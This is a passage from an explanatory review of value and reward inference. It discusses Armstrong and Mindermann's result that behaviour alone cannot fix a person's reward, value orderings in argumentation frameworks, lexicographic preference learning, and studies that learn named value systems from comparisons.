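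They prove that any reward function can explain any behaviour. The proof is trivial, as they say themselves, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour anyway. They then construct three absurd explanations that fit everyone:

- The person wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she does, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
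- At every moment she wants to avoid doing what she does, and her planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that trying to rule out such contrived explanations by preferring simple ones makes matters worse. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A short program can construct each of the absurd explanations from the behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler. A realistic explanation has to include many details of human bias. In one experiment, for instance, irrelevant numbers affected how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

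Simplicity also fails to distinguish a realistic explanation from its opposite. If one reverses the sign of the reward and makes the planner pursue the reverse of whatever reward it receives, the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer. A machine that adopted the reversed reward would work against what the person wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the claims about the absurd and reversed explanations, given a programming language in which a few basic operations are short. They conjecture that realistic explanations are longer, and support this with evidence from psychology and the failure of past attempts to find a simple theory of human rationality. Even without the conjecture, the reversed explanation shows that behaviour and simplicity can't determine what someone wants.

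They conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about goals or rationality that she can't derive from observation. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone wanted and where that person went wrong.

The earlier example of a board whose members like research illustrates such an assumption. An observer can learn from the verdicts that this liking affects how the board judges arguments, but to call the effect an error, she must assume that the liking should not affect those judgments.

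### When the attacks are unknown

In argumentation, the attack graph, which shows which arguments attack which, can play the role of the planner. Together with a value ordering, it determines the verdicts. If an observer knows the verdicts and the value labels but not the attacks, many combinations of attack graph and value ordering can explain the verdicts.

An ordering remains possible if at least one accepted argument promotes the value it ranks first, because some attack graph then makes the ordering fit the verdicts. To construct this graph, let that argument attack every rejected argument, and include no other attacks. All its attacks succeed because its value ranks highest, and nothing attacks the accepted arguments. If only rejected arguments promote the first-ranked value, no graph makes the ordering fit, because no accepted argument can defeat those rejected arguments.

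| Accepted set | Orderings that fit the known attacks | Orderings that fit some attack graph |
|---|---|---|
| {*b*, *d*} | 1 | 4 |
| {*a*, *b*, *d*} | 2 | 6 |
| {*a*, *c*, *d*} | 3 | 6 |

For {*b*, *d*}, the observer can exclude only the two orderings that put health first, because the board rejected the only argument for health. For the other two sets, she can't exclude any ordering. She can also explain sets that no ordering could produce under the known attacks, such as {*a*, *d*} and {*b*, *c*, *d*}. Further disputes don't help if their attacks are unknown too.

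Preferring simple graphs doesn't solve this either. Any explanation of {*a*, *b*, *d*} needs at least one attack, since some accepted argument has to defeat *c*. A single attack by *b* on *c* is enough. Both arguments promote privacy, so this attack succeeds under all six orderings, and the verdicts would then give an observer no information about the board's values. The hospital's actual dispute has three attacks, so an observer who chose the graph with the fewest attacks could lose all the information in the verdicts.

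The reversed reward also has an exact counterpart. An audience could reverse the defeat rule, so that an attack fails when the attacked argument's value ranks below the attacker's. If its value ordering is also reversed, every attack has the same outcome as before. A board that ranks health first and follows its values therefore reaches the same verdicts as a board that ranks health last and judges against its values. No further dispute could distinguish them, even if the attacks and labels were known. An observer has to make the normative assumption, which hardly anyone would object to, that audiences judge in favour of what they value.

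The analogy fails in one respect, because an attack graph is easier to check than a planner. An observer can read the arguments. Argument *b* recommends keeping the records private and *a* recommends sharing them, so a graph with no attack between them is hard to believe. She can also ask the board members whether they see *b* as an objection to *a*. A planner, by contrast, is hidden in a person's head, and people only partly know their own biases. Readers of the same arguments may still disagree about the attacks, and trusting the members' answers requires another assumption. But that assumption concerns one question at a time, so it is easier to examine than a theory of human rationality.

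### Lexicographic preferences

Most reward models let a large gain in one respect make up for a small loss in another, but a value ordering does not. Its closest equivalent in machine learning is a lexicographic preference, which compares options the way a dictionary orders words, by the most important criterion first, then by the second if they tie, and so on.

*Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) describes LORI, a method that infers a list of reward functions, in order of priority, from counts of how often someone chose each option over each other option. The counts may conflict, either because one person is inconsistent or because the data come from several people who disagree. LORI looks for the list that represents the choices as accurately as possible, without assuming that any list fits perfectly.

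LORI infers the criteria as well as their order, so nobody has to label anything in advance. But the inferred criteria have no names, and someone has to work out afterwards whether the first one stands for health or for something that merely accompanies it. An observer who learns from arguments starts with named values and infers only their order.

Prakken's rule for comparing precedents by their sets of values is also lexicographic, because the highest-ranked value found in only one of the sets decides between them. The defeat rule instead compares only two values at a time, and only where someone has made an attack. A lexicographic chooser with the ordering P > T > H therefore shares no records, and neither does the board that adds up weights, but the board that judges the four arguments shares anonymised records.

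It can also be hard to tell whether someone ranks values strictly or weighs them. Suppose health, privacy and thrift have weights of 4, 3 and 2. The weights and the strict ranking H > P > T give the same result in every comparison between the three policies, because each pair of policies differs in only two values. They give different results when one option serves only health and the other serves both privacy and thrift. The strict ranking favours the first option, but the weights favour the second by 5 to 4. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, both methods would favour the first option even in that comparison. To find out whether an audience makes trade-offs, an observer has to look for choices between one greater value and several lesser ones.

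### Learning explicit value systems

Learned rewards usually don't refer to any named value. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) tie rewards to a given list of named values in two steps. They first learn what each value means in a particular setting, using comparisons in which experts rate how much better one trajectory serves that value than another. They then use inverse reinforcement learning to infer how much weight an agent gives each value.

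Their example is a choice between a short route through a city and a longer one on a highway. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. An agent that gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets a total of −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the highway, so it takes the highway. An observer who assumed a strict ranking would conclude that the agent puts sustainability first.

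However, "twice the weight" depends on the units. Measuring efficiency in units half as large doubles its scores, so equal weights then describe the same agent. The choice shows only that, in the original units, efficiency has less than about 2.7 times the weight of sustainability.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In the first, a firefighter in a burning building balances professionalism, which means following good practice, against proximity, which means saving people no matter what. The simulation has 1,200 possible situations, and the method learned each value's meaning from 10,000 comparisons. It recovered the weights of six simulated agents to within 0.002 and correctly predicted over 99% of their preferences between random pairs of trajectories.

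The second simulation uses 714 road segments from Shanghai and three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The method sometimes inferred the wrong weights. For an agent with weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, it inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. The inferred weights still produced the same route choices, apart from ties, and correctly predicted 95% of other pairs. Fuel use and travel time tend to be low on the same roads, so the method could shift weight between sustainability and efficiency without changing the routes.

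For all ten agents in this simulation, the average inferred weights ranked the values correctly wherever the true weights differed. An ordering may therefore be easier to recover than exact weights, although ten simulated agents are weak evidence.

The high accuracy shows mainly that the method can recover values from choices generated by its own model. The simulated agents chose by adding up weighted values, as the method assumes, and the algorithm had access to their full policies instead of a sample of their trips. It also learned from comparisons that gave the exact numerical strength of each preference, which people can rarely supply. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say the next step is to use real data on sequences of decisions.

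*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by part of the same group, used real choices between train journeys. People needed to say only which of two options they preferred, or that they were indifferent. The algorithm learns one shared meaning for each value, sorts people into groups and gives each group its own weights. Two measures guide the grouping. Representativeness is the average share of a person's comparisons that their group's weights predict correctly. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree, so it is low if two groups are nearly identical. The researchers also examined whether the groups reflected people's stated reasons for travelling, such as business or shopping. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement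 Learning* (2026) also combines shared meanings with separate groups.

Grouping people avoids forcing one ordering on a board whose members disagree. But it requires everyone to understand the values in the same way, much as the inverse problem requires shared labels. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that people may not share this understanding, because some see fairness as balanced give and take and others as an equal division of work.

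### What accepted arguments add and what they cost

The clearest advantage of arguments is that they include reasons. An observer who sees only that the board shares records with names cannot tell whether the board ranks health above privacy or does not think privacy is at stake. If the board also accepts *b*, it acknowledges that sharing exposes what patients told their doctors, which rules out the second explanation. The participatory energy survey described earlier added written reasons to choices for a similar purpose.

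Arguments also come with named values, so a forced preference about patient records also applies to ward cameras. The work on explicit value systems shows that comparisons can achieve this too, but someone has to teach the system what each value means, which took thousands of comparisons per value in the simulations. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that far fewer can be enough if a value depends linearly on the features of each action. In that case, comparisons among well-chosen trajectories can determine the value's reward function with only one more trajectory than there are features. The road simulation has three features, so four trajectories would be enough.

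An observer of arguments has to know the attacks and the labels before she starts, and mistakes in either can reverse the ordering she infers. A preference learner who only wants to rank the options needs neither the attacks nor the labels.

Comparing policies may even be a quicker way to learn an ordering than looking at accepted arguments. In the patient-records dispute, knowing every argument the audience accepts still leaves an average of 2.33 possible orderings. Comparing all three policies with one another would reveal the complete ordering, because each comparison sets two values against each other, including health against thrift. This again depends on the scores being right.

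The most serious drawback of an ordering is that it contains no amounts. Suppose the board pays £10,000 to remove the names from one set of records but refuses to pay £1 million for another set that is just as sensitive. The first decision requires privacy to rank above thrift, and the second requires the reverse. Weights remove the contradiction, because the board may value the protection at more than £10,000 and less than £1 million. A decision about a bill of £100,000 would narrow the range. An observer with only an ordering could split thrift into small and large savings, but she would have to decide beforehand whether £100,000 is small or large.

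### Tests against standard preference learning

The closest experiment, *Argumentative Reward Learning* (Ward, Belardinelli and Toni, 2022), combines argumentation with a reward model. It treats trajectories through a maze as arguments. Two trajectories attack each other if they are far enough apart at any step, on the grounds that they represent conflicting choices about what to do. The preferred extensions of this framework are groups of similar trajectories. The method ranks these groups using a person's comparisons of individual trajectories, and extends the ranking to trajectories she never compared.

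With 100 trajectories, this turned 100 human comparisons into 4,115. Ward and colleagues then trained a reward model on them with the Bradley–Terry formula and compared it with a model trained on the original comparisons alone:

| Source of the comparisons | Accuracy without argumentation | Accuracy with argumentation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human comparisons | 0.798 | 0.847 |
| 200 human comparisons | 0.896 | 0.893 |
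| 4,115 simulated comparisons | 0.895 | 0.954 |

The programs trained on the resulting rewards also moved through the maze more sensibly in all three cases. But in a further experiment, which repeatedly collected new trajectories and comparisons, the program with argumentation failed to move meaningfully through the maze, while the one without it succeeded.

The gain with 100 comparisons suggests that argumentation can help when human feedback is scarce, but it comes from one maze and one reward model per condition. The experiment also provides little evidence about inferring values, because the "arguments" give no reasons and promote no values, and the attacks depend only on distance. Much of the benefit may come from assuming that people judge similar trajectories alike, which a method without argumentation could also do.

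No published study appears to test an ordering inferred from accepted arguments directly against standard preference learning. For a fair test, the same people would have to judge arguments and choose between options in the same disputes. Researchers would then predict each person's decisions in new disputes from each kind of data separately. They would also have to count the time spent writing down the attacks and labels, since it could otherwise be used to collect more comparisons.
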